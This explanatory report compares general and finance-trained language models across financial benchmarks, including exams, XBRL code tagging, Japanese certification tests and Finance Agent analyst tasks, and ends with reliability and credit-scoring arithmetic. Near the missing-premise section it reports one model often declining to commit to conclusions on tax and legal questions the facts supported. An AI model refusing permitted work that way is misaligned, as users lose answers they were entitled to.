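If better general models can already do most of what finance training teaches, the same training should improve a stronger base model less. Several teams have applied the same training to two base models, which allows a rough test. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *DianJin-R1* with models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* gives results for two Japanese finance models. The last column of the table shows the share of the base model's errors that training removed, because a model that starts at 85% has less room to improve than one that starts at 55%.

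| Test | Weaker base | Stronger base | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINESSE-Bench questions, self-distilled | 75.2 → 78.0 | 84.2 → 85.2 | 11%, then 6% |
| FINESSE-Bench questions, reinforcement learning | 56.0 → 59.0 | 61.0 → 64.0 | 7%, then 8% |
| Japanese financial exams and sentiment | 66.9 → 72.5 | 71.0 → 71.8 | 17%, then 3% |
| Chinese financial exams (CFLUE) | 69.4 → 80.3 | 78.0 → 86.7 | 36%, then 40% |
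| FinQA | 66.7 → 77.7 | 79.5 → 80.8 | 33%, then 6% |
| Checking customer-service calls for violations | 55.0 → 94.5 | 56.5 → 96.0 | 88%, then 91% |

The gain from finance training is smaller for the stronger base model in four of the six rows when measured in points, and in three when measured by the share of errors removed. The base models in each pair differ in size, and the Japanese pair comes from different companies, so strength may not be the only cause. This is reasonable evidence that gains on public financial tests tend to shrink as base models get stronger, but not that they always do.

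The compliance test is the clear exception, and it resembles Bridgewater's filtering tasks more than an exam. It used 200 conversations from a real Chinese customer-service operation, and models had to judge whether the agent had broken a rule under detailed guidelines. More general ability hardly helped. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model scored 55.5%, little better than a coin toss, and even DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, reached only 67.5%. But when Zhu and colleagues turned the guidelines into a series of steps for the Qwen model to work through, it scored 95.0%, so it could apply the rules once it had them. Training taught those rules to a smaller model, which needed one call per conversation instead of about eight.

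Some of the older gains probably also came from teaching a model to reason at length, which newer base models have usually already been trained to do. DianJin's base had no such training, and the finance training included thousands of worked solutions. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 71.4% to 76.6%, although none of the training was general mathematics. A same-base comparison includes these general gains as well as any specific to finance. To separate the two, a developer would also have to train a copy of the base on equally good problems from another field, which none of these teams did.

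Progress in general models has been much larger than any of the gains from finance training measured on FINESSE-Bench. In Hayrapetyan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored 61.0%, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 75.2% without any finance training by the team. Reinforcement learning on finance raised the older model's score only to 64.0%. The reasoning settings for the two models may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the 14-point gap between them. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* predicted that adaptation would become harder as base models improved, and that seems to be right for the financial knowledge that exams test.

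These results don't measure what finance training would do for a frontier model. The largest base model in the table has 35 billion weights, and outsiders can't download a closed frontier model to train it. Extending the trend would suggest a gain close to zero on exam questions, but the self-distilled results cover only three models, and the smallest gain was eight questions.

The tests may not be good enough to detect a gain at that level either. In Stanishevskii and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% on the exam-style questions, 12 points below the older GPT-5.2, which also marked the answers. That gap is more likely to reflect settings or marking than a real loss of financial knowledge, and it is larger than any gain from finance training on this benchmark. The most useful next experiment would apply self-distilled training to a very large open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6,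 and test it on both public exams and a firm's private rules. If the pattern in the smaller models holds, the score on the private rules will rise a lot while the exam score barely changes.

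## Financial terms, languages and local rules that general models miss

A model can pass a finance exam and still misread a footnote in a company's accounts. General models tend to fall short on finance in four ways. They can misread ordinary words that have a special financial meaning, lack rare facts and codes, apply the wrong country's rules, or miss changes that came after their training data ended. A bigger model, a search system and further training can each help with some of these problems more than others.

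### Words with a special meaning

Under the equity method, a company records its share of the profits of a business it influences but doesn't control. In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence from a Google filing about shares "accounted for under the equity method" and asked for the matching reporting code. The model picked MajorityEquityInterest, which is wrong because a majority owner normally controls the business. After fine-tuning, it picked the right code, EquityMethodInvestments.

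Retrieval doesn't easily fix this kind of mistake, because a common word like "equity" gives a model no obvious cue to look it up. An unfamiliar acronym, such as KIID (Key Investor Information Document) in European fund documents, is easier to notice, and a firm can define it in a glossary in the prompt.

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* directly tests whether models know financial acronyms. Dragon LLM, the suite's developer, further trained five general instruction-following models on about two million examples, mainly in English, French and German. About 54% of the examples were financial, 20% translations and 16% general text. Before and after this training, the team asked each model what financial acronyms stood for, without any surrounding text. The table shows the share each model got right.

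| Base model | English, before | English, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Training improved every model. In English, the trained 8B Llama scored 0.48, about the same as the untrained 70B model (0.47), which is roughly nine times its size. But all five trained models scored about 0.5, so they still missed about half of the acronyms, and the largest model gained only half as much as the smallest.

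The models did much worse in French, where the best score after training, 0.37, was lower than the worst English score before training. The developers blame the base models' mostly English training data. Yet on multiple-choice finance questions that the team translated into French, the three larger base models scored only 3 to 5 points lower than in English. A model that has learned about bond yields in English can apparently use that knowledge in French, but it probably has to see a French acronym in French text to learn what it stands for. The French list may also have been harder than the English one.

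These scores overstate the practical problem, because real documents often give the full name beside an acronym's first use. For acronyms that are not spelled out, a glossary would probably be cheaper than training a model.

### What else the training changed

Dragon LLM also ran its three larger models on twelve other English finance tests. Qwen 32B improved on ten and got worse on two. Llama 70B improved on six and got worse on six, while Gemma 12B improved on four, got worse on four and stayed level on four. Results on the French versions were similar. None of the three improved on the English sentences from the Federal Reserve, and Llama 70B's score there fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

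The biggest gain was on FiQA, a sentiment test, where Qwen 32B rose from 0.44 to 0.85. The untrained Gemma, little more than a third of Qwen's size, scored 0.69 there. Qwen's low starting score may therefore be due more to the format of its answers than to ignorance of finance.

Training also lowered Qwen 32B's coding score from 0.88 to 0.50. Forgetting is the likely cause, since only 2.2% of the training examples involved reasoning, mathematics or code. The way the trained model laid out its code may also have contributed, because the untrained Qwen's score drops to 0.37 when the test leaves out the usual chat format. Gemma's coding score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while Llama 70B's rose slightly. Toxicity scores on 860 hostile prompts were just as hard to predict. After training on the same data, Llama 70B's nearly tripled and Qwen 32B's fell by two-thirds, although both stayed low.

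The team also measured faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the supplied document supports. It fell from 0.90 to 0.84 for Llama 70B and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Gemma, and stayed at 0.85 for Qwen. Such a drop would be a serious drawback for a bank that wants answers it can trace to a source, but the language model that marked the answers was unreliable. In one case, the document listed two cash-flow figures without saying which year each belonged to. The trained Llama's answer, "$5,641", matched the answer key but scored 0.20 for faithfulness. The untrained Llama gave the other figure in a full sentence and scored 1.00.

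A second marking tool also gave all three trained models slightly lower faithfulness scores, so the small decline may well be real. But the trained models give shorter answers, and both tools could be biased against those. The first tool also found fewer incorrect claims in the trained models' answers. Llama 70B's error rate, for example, fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

The gains in language were more consistent. After training, the three larger models replied in the language of the question 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 87% to 95% before. Scores on a test of translating financial documents, which covered eight languages, rose by about 15% on average. A multilingual firm might care more about these gains than about a few points on a sentiment test.

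### Choosing among thousands of accounting codes

Companies listed in the United States attach a code to each figure in their accounts so that software can read it. The codes belong to a system called XBRL, and the official American list has more than 17,000, many of them nearly identical. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives the example of a debt, which needs different codes for its face amount, fair value and carrying amount.

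Wang, Patel and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 10,000 examples covering 139 common codes. They tested these models, and several that had not been fine-tuned, on the common codes and on FNXL, a dataset that covers 2,794 codes and supplied no training examples. The table shows the percentage of figures each model coded correctly.

| Model | 139 common codes | FNXL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 3.6 |
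| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.8 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 63.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, fine-tuned | 80.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 42.4 |

On the common codes, model size and training both helped a great deal, and the small fine-tuned Llama slightly beat GPT-4o. On FNXL it fell far behind, and even the best of four versions of its training reached only 35.7%. A model evidently learns something about the task from training on 139 codes, but not the meaning of thousands of others.

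Written notes help here too, as ASDA's skill files did on exam questions. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on the 139 common codes rose from 70.7% to 78.3% when it used notes it had written from its own mistakes. When it wrote the notes without seeing the right answers, its accuracy reached only 71.1%.

With enough labelled examples, small models can handle a few thousand codes. Tsai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging*, trained models on 9.1 million labelled figures from US filings. Their best small model for this part of the task, a version of BERT pretrained on such filings, chose the right one of 3,420 codes 83.8% of the time. The researchers made the task easier by telling the model which number to label and by merging the standard codes that appeared fewer than 100 times. They also merged the codes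 that companies had invented, which made up most of the 446,338 codes in the data.

Companies' own labels are sometimes wrong too. An accountant checked twelve that the training method had marked as suspicious and found nine were wrong.

*XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a specialised model with a general one. A small fine-tuned model writes a description of the figure, and a search model finds the ten official code descriptions closest to it. ChatGPT-3.5 then compares the candidates over several rounds, and the system chooses the code that wins most often. On part of FNXL, this system was right 86.2% of the time, against 83.5% for an earlier system without the last step. But its F1 score averaged across codes was 0.51, so it still did badly on many of the rare ones.

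*FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task than these experiments by requiring a search of the full official list, with 17,688 codes, for figures from 142 annual reports. It tested thirteen language models without training them for the task. A search model picked the 200 closest codes for each figure, and the language model chose among them. The best, DeepSeek-V3, was right 18.9% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 18.3% of the time. Fino1-8B, a finance model, scored 8.1%, slightly less than the general Llama 3.1 8B.

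Search was part of the problem. It included the right code among its 200 candidates for only about a third of the figures, and did especially badly on figures from tables. But even when the researchers made sure the right code was on the list, DeepSeek-V3 reached only 21.4%. The models may have had too little information, because the description of each figure and its surroundings averaged only about 60 tokens.

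The researchers also compared the language models with small classifiers trained on the task, this time requiring every model to find the figures as well as label them. When every figure counted equally, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.12. When every code counted equally, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher, with 0.07 against 0.02. The classifier had learned the common codes from its training examples, while the general model could make some use of the official definitions of codes it had rarely or never seen. These results are a good argument for a combination like the one Hu and colleagues built.

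All thirteen models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A frontier model from late 2026 would probably do much better on the full list, especially if it could read the whole filing and look up definitions.

### Japanese tax, accounting and banking rules

Most finance tests for AI models are in English and assume American rules. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) instead tests twelve recent models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams. Two of the exams are for bookkeepers, and the others are for public accountants, tax accountants, financial planners and bank counter staff. About 60% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require numerical answers, completed forms or essays. One tax question includes diagrams of plots of land and requires the model to calculate how much inheritance tax each heir owes.

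The models answered first from memory, then again with web access and a terminal for running calculations. The table shows seven of the twelve. Overall scores are percentages, with each exam weighted equally.

| Model | Weights | Tax accountants' exam, no tools | Overall, no tools | Overall, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 79.4 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 73.7 | 93.6 | 97.3 |
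| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 60.7 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 48.1 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 39.9 | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 23.6 | 57.7 | 87.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Open | 18.5 | 50.9 | 75.8 |

The two strongest models scored at least 96% on every exam except the one for tax accountants. They have nearly closed the gap in Japanese rules, at least on questions with a settled answer. The tax exam's answer key came from a preparatory school rather than the examiners, so a few of the marks lost there may be disputable.

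Without tools, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12.4 points behind Claude Fable 5. Weaker general ability probably doesn't explain the gap, because Kimi's developer reports that Kimi beats GPT-6 Astra on a programming test, 65.7% to 58.2%. Sugiura and colleagues found that missing knowledge was the most common cause of failed answers and that arithmetic errors were rare. Models often stated the purpose of a legal provision correctly but couldn't list its requirements.

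Larger open-weight models generally scored higher on the knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and score across the nine tested. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models about twice its size, so training data and methods must matter too.

Web access helped the weaker models most. GLM 5.3 Flash gained almost 30 points, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model shrank to 4.4 points. The team examined the searches of four models, which most often used the Japanese government's database of statutes. These scores may slightly overstate the models' performance, since the team ran each model in two or three agent programs and reported its best result.

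The ranking changed little when the models had tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro had access to the same statutes as GPT-6 Astra and still did worse. Prior training on Japanese tax law probably helps a model select what to look up and apply it, so retrieval doesn't fully replace that training.

This puts a Japanese bank that wants to train its own model at a disadvantage, because it would have to start from an open-weight model, well behind the best closed ones. Training on Japanese law and accounting might make up the difference, but no finance-trained model was tested on these exams. The trained model would also have to beat the same open-weight model with a search tool, which added 9.5 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's score without extra training.

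### Facts newer than the training data

A larger model can't close the last gap, because training data that ends in January can't contain a tax rate that parliament sets in June. Further training can add the new rate, but the firm would have to retrain the model after each change. Retrieval suits this gap best, provided the source is up to date. In one of the Japanese tests, a model answered a question wrongly from memory, but got it right after fetching the statutes in force on the date the exam specified.

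The Japanese scores are weaker evidence on this gap than the exam dates suggest. All six exams took place after the latest reported training cut-off, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but developers had reported no cut-off for nine of the twelve models. Much of the law the exams covered was also older than 2026, so a model could answer many questions without knowing about any recent change.

The prompts also specified which date's law to apply. A customer who asks a bank about inheritance tax will rarely give a date, and a model may answer from memory with last year's allowance instead of checking the current one. A firm can reduce this risk by putting the current date in every prompt and requiring the model to search for any rate, threshold or deadline.

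Reporting codes also change, because the body that sets American accounting standards releases a new list each year. *Herculean* (2026), a test of financial agents, includes a tool for looking up codes in the 2020 to 2024 lists. It matches each filing to the list that filing used, so a model checking a 2021 filing sees the 2021 definitions. A fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, has no labelled examples of a new code until companies start using it.

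## How accurate general models are on analysts' work

General models have become very good at certification exams. They are improving quickly at analysts' work too, but they still make too many mistakes to do it unsupervised. An exam usually states which year's rules apply, and every question has a settled answer. An analyst has to choose the source, the period and the accounting definition herself, and a wrong choice can spoil an otherwise correct calculation.

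### The CFA exams

The CFA qualification has three levels. Level I has standalone multiple-choice questions, and Level II has multiple-choice questions about longer cases. Level III adds written answers and focuses on portfolio management. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general models on 980 questions from mock exams. The table shows the percentage scores of six of these models when prompted to reason step by step.

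| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

GPT-4 missed the Level III pass mark, an average of 63% across the exam's two parts, by one point. GPT-4o and all six of the newer models passed every level. By comparison, 44% of the 9,898 people who took Level II in August 2025 passed, according to CFA Institute (2025), which runs the exams.

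Those candidates sat the real exam, while the models answered questions from 2024 and 2025 practice packs, which may have been in some models' training data. The researchers also took their pass marks from earlier studies. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to mark the written answers, and automatic markers tend to favour long ones. This bias probably didn't decide which models passed, because many leading models also passed in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), which tested 23 models on mock Level III exams and also had people grade the essays.

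Ethics was the weakest subject for the best models. They got roughly 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong, which is only four or five mistakes out of about 24 questions.

CFA Institute's head of education says that the models' success is "limited to structured test environments". The institute sells the exam, so it has an obvious reason to say this, but tests built to resemble analysts' work support his claim.

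### What Finance Agent tests

The best-known of these tests is *Finance Agent* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Its second version has 927 questions about public companies, set at the level of a second- or third-year analyst at an investment bank. Vals AI bases its scores on 450 of them, which it keeps private. A model has two hours per question and six tools, including a search of US company filings, a web search, a calculator and a record of share prices.

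One of the published examples is about Centene, a US health insurer. The model has to say whether Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care, and the strictest minimum is 85%. In millions of dollars:

2020: 86,264 / 100,055 = 86.2%

2025: 157,702 / 171,556 = 91.9%

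Centene was above the minimum in both years and closer to it in 2020. Its accounts also give a larger revenue figure that includes fees for services. A model that divided by that figure would get 86,264 / 103,800 = 83.1% for 2020 and wrongly answer that Centene owed a rebate, even though both numbers come from the accounts and the arithmetic is correct.

The model in the example avoided this trap and passed every check. Its answer also included the facts that the minimum applies to individual plans, not to the whole company, and that Centene had set aside $238 million for such rebates at the end of 2020. A strict accountant could therefore answer that Centene did owe rebates. Vals AI wants each question to have one unambiguous answer, which is evidently hard to achieve.

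### Partial and strict scoring

Three language models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers the answer is useless without, and an answer that fails one scores zero. Partial scoring gives other answers credit for the checks they pass, while strict scoring gives credit only to answers that pass every check.

Take an invented question with four checks worth 5, 2, 2 and 1 points, of which only the 5-point check is a dealbreaker.

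| Answer | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 100% | 100% |
| Misses only the 1-point check | 90% | 0% |
| Misses only the dealbreaker | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the three | 63% | 33% |

In June 2026, the best scores on the second version were 57.9% with partial credit and under 46% with strict scoring. By 19 August, they had risen to 60.6% and 50.9%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026). When Vals AI archived the version in October, they had reached 65.4% and 55.8%, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon first on partial credit.

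If both October figures belong to Argon, 55.8 of its 65.4 points came from fully correct answers and 9.6 from partly correct ones. If partly correct answers received 70% of the credit on average, about 14% of answers were partly correct and 30% received no credit. Most of the answers that were not fully correct would then be wrong on something essential, which is worse for a bank than a missing detail.

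### Which questions the models get wrong

Models do best at finding and summarising information and worst at building valuations. The scores below are partial scores, and each is the highest that any model got on that type of question, so no single model did this well on every type.

| Type of question | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| General qualitative | Compare how Walmart, Costco and Target use their cash | 83.4% |
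| General quantitative | Compare how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their stock | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measure how a company's shares reacted to the sale of a business | 79.7% |
| Adjustments | Work out profit after excluding one-off items | 60.5% |
| Comparables | Rank large US banks by capital above the required minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Work out the prices paid in past takeovers as multiples of profit | 49.8% |
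| Financial modelling | Value a company from its projected cash flows | 34.5% |

The difficult types of question require putting figures from several companies on the same basis. To compare takeovers of oil and gas companies, for instance, an analyst normally adds exploration costs back to profit, but the question may not include that instruction. A bank could put that convention in a written skill, but it is harder to write down everything an analyst might find in a footnote.

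Small differences also matter in a valuation. On one such question, Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the checks after 12 rounds. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, took 34 rounds, and its final numbers were close to the expected ones but not close enough to earn credit. Vals AI had tightened its rounding rules for this version. The modelling score may be a little harsh, since some bankers would accept a valuation whose error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts behind it.

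On tests of longer work, results vary widely with the task and how it is marked. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested eight agents on tasks written by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, which require working across many files and programs. In January 2026, the best agent completed 24.0% of them on the first try. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks in building spreadsheet models, the best pass rate Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, for OpenAI's Astra running in the company's coding tool. Astra running in ChatGPT passed only 7.9%. Yet several AI models score above 75% on Vals AI's own test of building financial models in Excel. A bank that read only one of these results could misjudge how much of junior analysts' spreadsheet work AI can do.

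### The newest scores

Finance Agent v2.1 replaced v2 in October 2026. According to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, v2.1 has new judges and revised questions and marking lists. The table combines archived v2 scores with scores from Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), dated 21 November. The last two columns show results from separate tests of building financial models in Excel and answering research questions about US corporate tax. The tax test uses strict scoring.

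| Model | Finance Agent v2 | Finance Agent v2.1 | Excel models | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 69.5% | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 68.6% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% | 75.8% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 67.2% | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 60.7% | 76.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 20.7% |

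Changing the questions and marking raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 9 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 2, which reversed their order, so gaps of a few points between models mean very little. The 9-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to be real, but it almost disappears on the Excel test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on company filings and Excel models but trails Gemini 4 Neon by 23 points on tax. A firm that wants help with all three kinds of work may need more than one general model.

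None of these models reaches 80% on company filings, the level Bridgewater's investors required for the much simpler job of sorting documents. Even a perfect model might not score 100%. Vals AI retired *CorpFin* (2026), its test on long credit agreements, in August because scores had stopped rising, with the best at 73.2%. Scores may have stalled because the models shared the same weaknesses, because some of the remaining questions had ambiguous or wrong answers, or both.

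Open-weight models are close behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 67.5% on v2.1, two points below Claude Fable 5.2. A bank that wanted to train its own model for this kind of research could start from Inkling 2 Small.

### A finance-trained model on the same test

Vals AI has tested at least one specialised model, Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, which is the Chinese company's general model Ling 3.0 Flash with further training on financial data. Both models have been tested on Finance Agent v2, so the specialised model can be compared with the general one it was built on.

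| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | General, the base model | 30.3% |
| Ling 3.0 Flash Fin | Specialised | 54.9% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | General | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | General | 57.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 65.4% |

The training added almost 25 points, far more than the few points that finance training added on exam-style questions. This is strong evidence that specialisation can still help with multi-step research, at least for a weak base model. However, the two runs may have used different settings. Ant Group also designed the model for long tasks that use tools, so part of the gain may come from learning to search and calculate rather than from learning finance. The company lists Finance Agent among its own evaluations, so it may have had this kind of question in mind.

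A firm choosing a model for accuracy would still have had little reason to pick the specialised one, which finished 26th of 81, behind several inexpensive general models. The specialised version isn't among the 43 models on the November index, so the index doesn't show how it compares with the newest general ones. Applying Ant Group's training to Inkling 2 Small would better test whether that training still helps a strong model.

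### How human analysts compare

The Finance Agent leaderboards don't include a human score. An analyst working alone for two hours would also make mistakes, so 65% could be well below an analyst's score or close to it.

The direct comparisons between people and models so far involve narrower tasks. People did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on Spörer's questions about annual reports if its failed searches are counted as errors, and better than GPT-4o at finding the planted errors in FinED-Bench. But people had weeks to work on the annual reports, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

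How easily mistakes can be spotted matters as well as how many there are. A junior analyst who can't find a figure will usually say so, and her manager learns which parts of her work need a second look. A model's output can read just as fluently when it uses the wrong denominator. A useful comparison would give analysts and models the same assignments and deadline, have senior bankers mark the results without knowing who produced them, and record how long each draft took to correct.

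### Questions with a missing premise

Clients and colleagues often leave out information an analyst needs. For example, a company might buy a machine for $100,000, expect it to be worthless after five years, and ask for the second year's depreciation charge. If the company spreads the cost evenly, the charge is $20,000. If it writes off 40% of the remaining value each year, the charge is 40% of $60,000, or $24,000. A careful analyst who didn't know the method would ask which one to use or give both answers.

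*RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how five general models and five finance models handle such gaps. The researchers took exam-style questions in English and Chinese and removed a premise from many of them, such as a valuation method, an accounting standard, a contract term or an assumption about interest rates. Two annotators checked that each altered question still read naturally but no longer had a single answer. These are the English scores for eight of the ten models.

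| Model | Kind | Complete questions | Premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | General | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | General | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 73.6% | 86.3% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | Finance | 58.5% | 84.7% |
| Fin-R1-7B | Finance | 54.1% | 83.7% |
| CFGPT2-7B | Finance | 47.5% | 73.6% |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | Finance | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| FinGPT-7B | Finance | 2.2% | 3.5% |

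Dai and colleagues conclude that general models tend to guess and that most finance models fail to identify the missing premise. The English scores rose when the premise was missing, which doesn't fit the first conclusion well. If a point means that the model noticed the missing premise, the general models noticed it almost nine times in ten. The paper gives incompatible descriptions of the improvement, calling it speculation in one place and recognition of missing information in another.

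The failure is clearer in Chinese, where GPT-5.1-mini's score fell from 80.8% to 68.5% when the premise was missing. The team attributes the drop to Chinese wording depending more on context.

The finance models did worse than every general model on both kinds of English question. Most of them are small, and the team didn't test them against their base models, so this is weak evidence that finance training causes guessing. DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT scored far below what random guessing on multiple-choice questions would earn, even when no premise was missing. They may have failed to produce the strict answer format that the prompt required. XuanYuan3 and Fin-R1 came within a few points of the general models when the premise was missing.

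Some newer models are too cautious. Vals AI found that GPT-6.1 Terra often declined to commit to a conclusion on legal and tax questions even when the facts supported one, and it scored 15.2% on the corporate tax test. A bank should therefore test a model on its own questions, both with all the necessary facts and with some missing. When facts are missing, a model that states its assumption and then answers is much more useful than one that refuses, and much safer than one that guesses without saying so.

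### Being right every time

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. If each attempt has a 97% chance of being correct, and attempts are independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row to the same question is only about 86% (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

A model's score on the CFA exams can vary between runs. In Patel and colleagues' study, GPT-5's score on the Level II exams had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, or about five questions out of 176, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's didn't vary at all. A model with a constant score may still get different questions wrong each time.

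Vals AI ran every model three times on Finance Agent v2 and reports the average score with its standard error. Neither figure shows whether a model got the same questions right each time. A model with an average strict score of 55.8% could get the same 55.8% of questions right in every run, or it could have a 55.8% chance on every question, in which case it would get a given question right in all three runs only 17% of the time (0.558³).

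These two models would need different supervision. A firm using the consistent model could learn which questions to give it, but would learn nothing new by repeating a question. If the model were inconsistent, the firm could ask each question three times and send it to an analyst whenever the answers differed. A firm could find out which kind of model it has by asking each of its own questions ten times and recording how often the answer changes.

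### Twenty steps in a row

Consistency matters more in long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. If an analysis has twenty steps and each is 98% reliable, then with independent errors the chance that all twenty succeed is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So one analysis in three contains a mistake, even though each step is almost always right. For 95% of analyses to contain no mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

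Real errors usually aren't independent. A model that misreads the year at the top of a table will probably take every figure from the wrong column. When errors cluster, more analyses are completely right, but the flawed ones contain more errors. With 98% reliability at each step, the share of flawless analyses is between 60%, if no two errors ever occur in the same analysis, and 98%, if all the steps always fail together.

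This may partly explain why models do well on CFA questions and badly on valuations. It can't fully explain the difference, because a valuation also requires judgement about which method and comparable companies to use.

### What checking changes

Checking each step before starting the next can greatly improve accuracy. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the system corrects every error it catches.

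| Checking | Errors left per step | All twenty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| Catches half of all errors | 1% | 82% |
| Catches 80% of all errors | 0.4% | 92% |
| Catches 80% of slips but no misunderstandings | 1.2% | 79% |

The last row covers a hypothetical case in which half of the errors are slips, such as copying the wrong digit, and half are misunderstandings, such as using the wrong definition of revenue. A second run of the same model may well repeat a misunderstanding, which a different model or a person is more likely to flag.

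Checks also raise false alarms. If the checker in the third row wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it will raise about one flag for every two analyses, and roughly three in five flags will mark real errors. An analyst can easily review that many, and reviewing them takes much less time than repeating the work.

Some kinds of checking are already cheap and accurate. Vals AI's ClaimBench contains 1,960 claims, each paired with an excerpt from a company's annual filing, and a model must classify the excerpt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. Language models got 99.2% to 100% right. Decider V1.2, a model that only chooses among fixed answers, got 99.7% right for about ten cents per thousand claims. Vals AI created the false claims by editing real text, for example by changing "less established" to "more established". Models make similar errors when they summarise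 filings, so firms have little excuse for leaving such errors in a report.

The same check wouldn't catch the wrong denominator in the Centene example, because the filing supports both revenue figures. The checker would also need to know which definition the analyst meant to use. Accounting rules provide some ready-made checks for spreadsheets, since a balance sheet that doesn't balance must contain an error.

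Omissions are harder to catch because there is no false statement to flag. In Vals AI's test of financial coaching for households, about 95% of the failed items were advice that the model had left out or given only in part. If analysts' reports have the same problem, a bank would do better to check each draft against a written list of what that type of report must contain.

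## Credit scoring, payment records and market forecasts

A credit card application contains very little text. The lender has a row of figures, such as income, debts and late payments, and perhaps several years of the applicant's transactions. Banks keep these records private, so the training data of general models contains hardly any of them. To set an interest rate and put money aside for losses, the lender needs the probability that the applicant will default rather than a written answer.

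General models have done best on work that depends on reading. Credit scoring and fraud detection depend on it less, so they are a hard test of the idea that general models will replace specialised ones. Forecasting share prices is a different test, because the input can be text but the model must predict something that has not happened yet.

### Ranking borrowers and estimating losses

A credit model has to rank borrowers by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

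The probabilities also have to match what happens, which is called calibration. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default and about 50 of them default, it is well calibrated for that group. Suppose each borrowed $10,000 and a default costs the lender 60% of the loan. The expected loss is:

1,000 × $10,000 × 5% × 60% = $300,000

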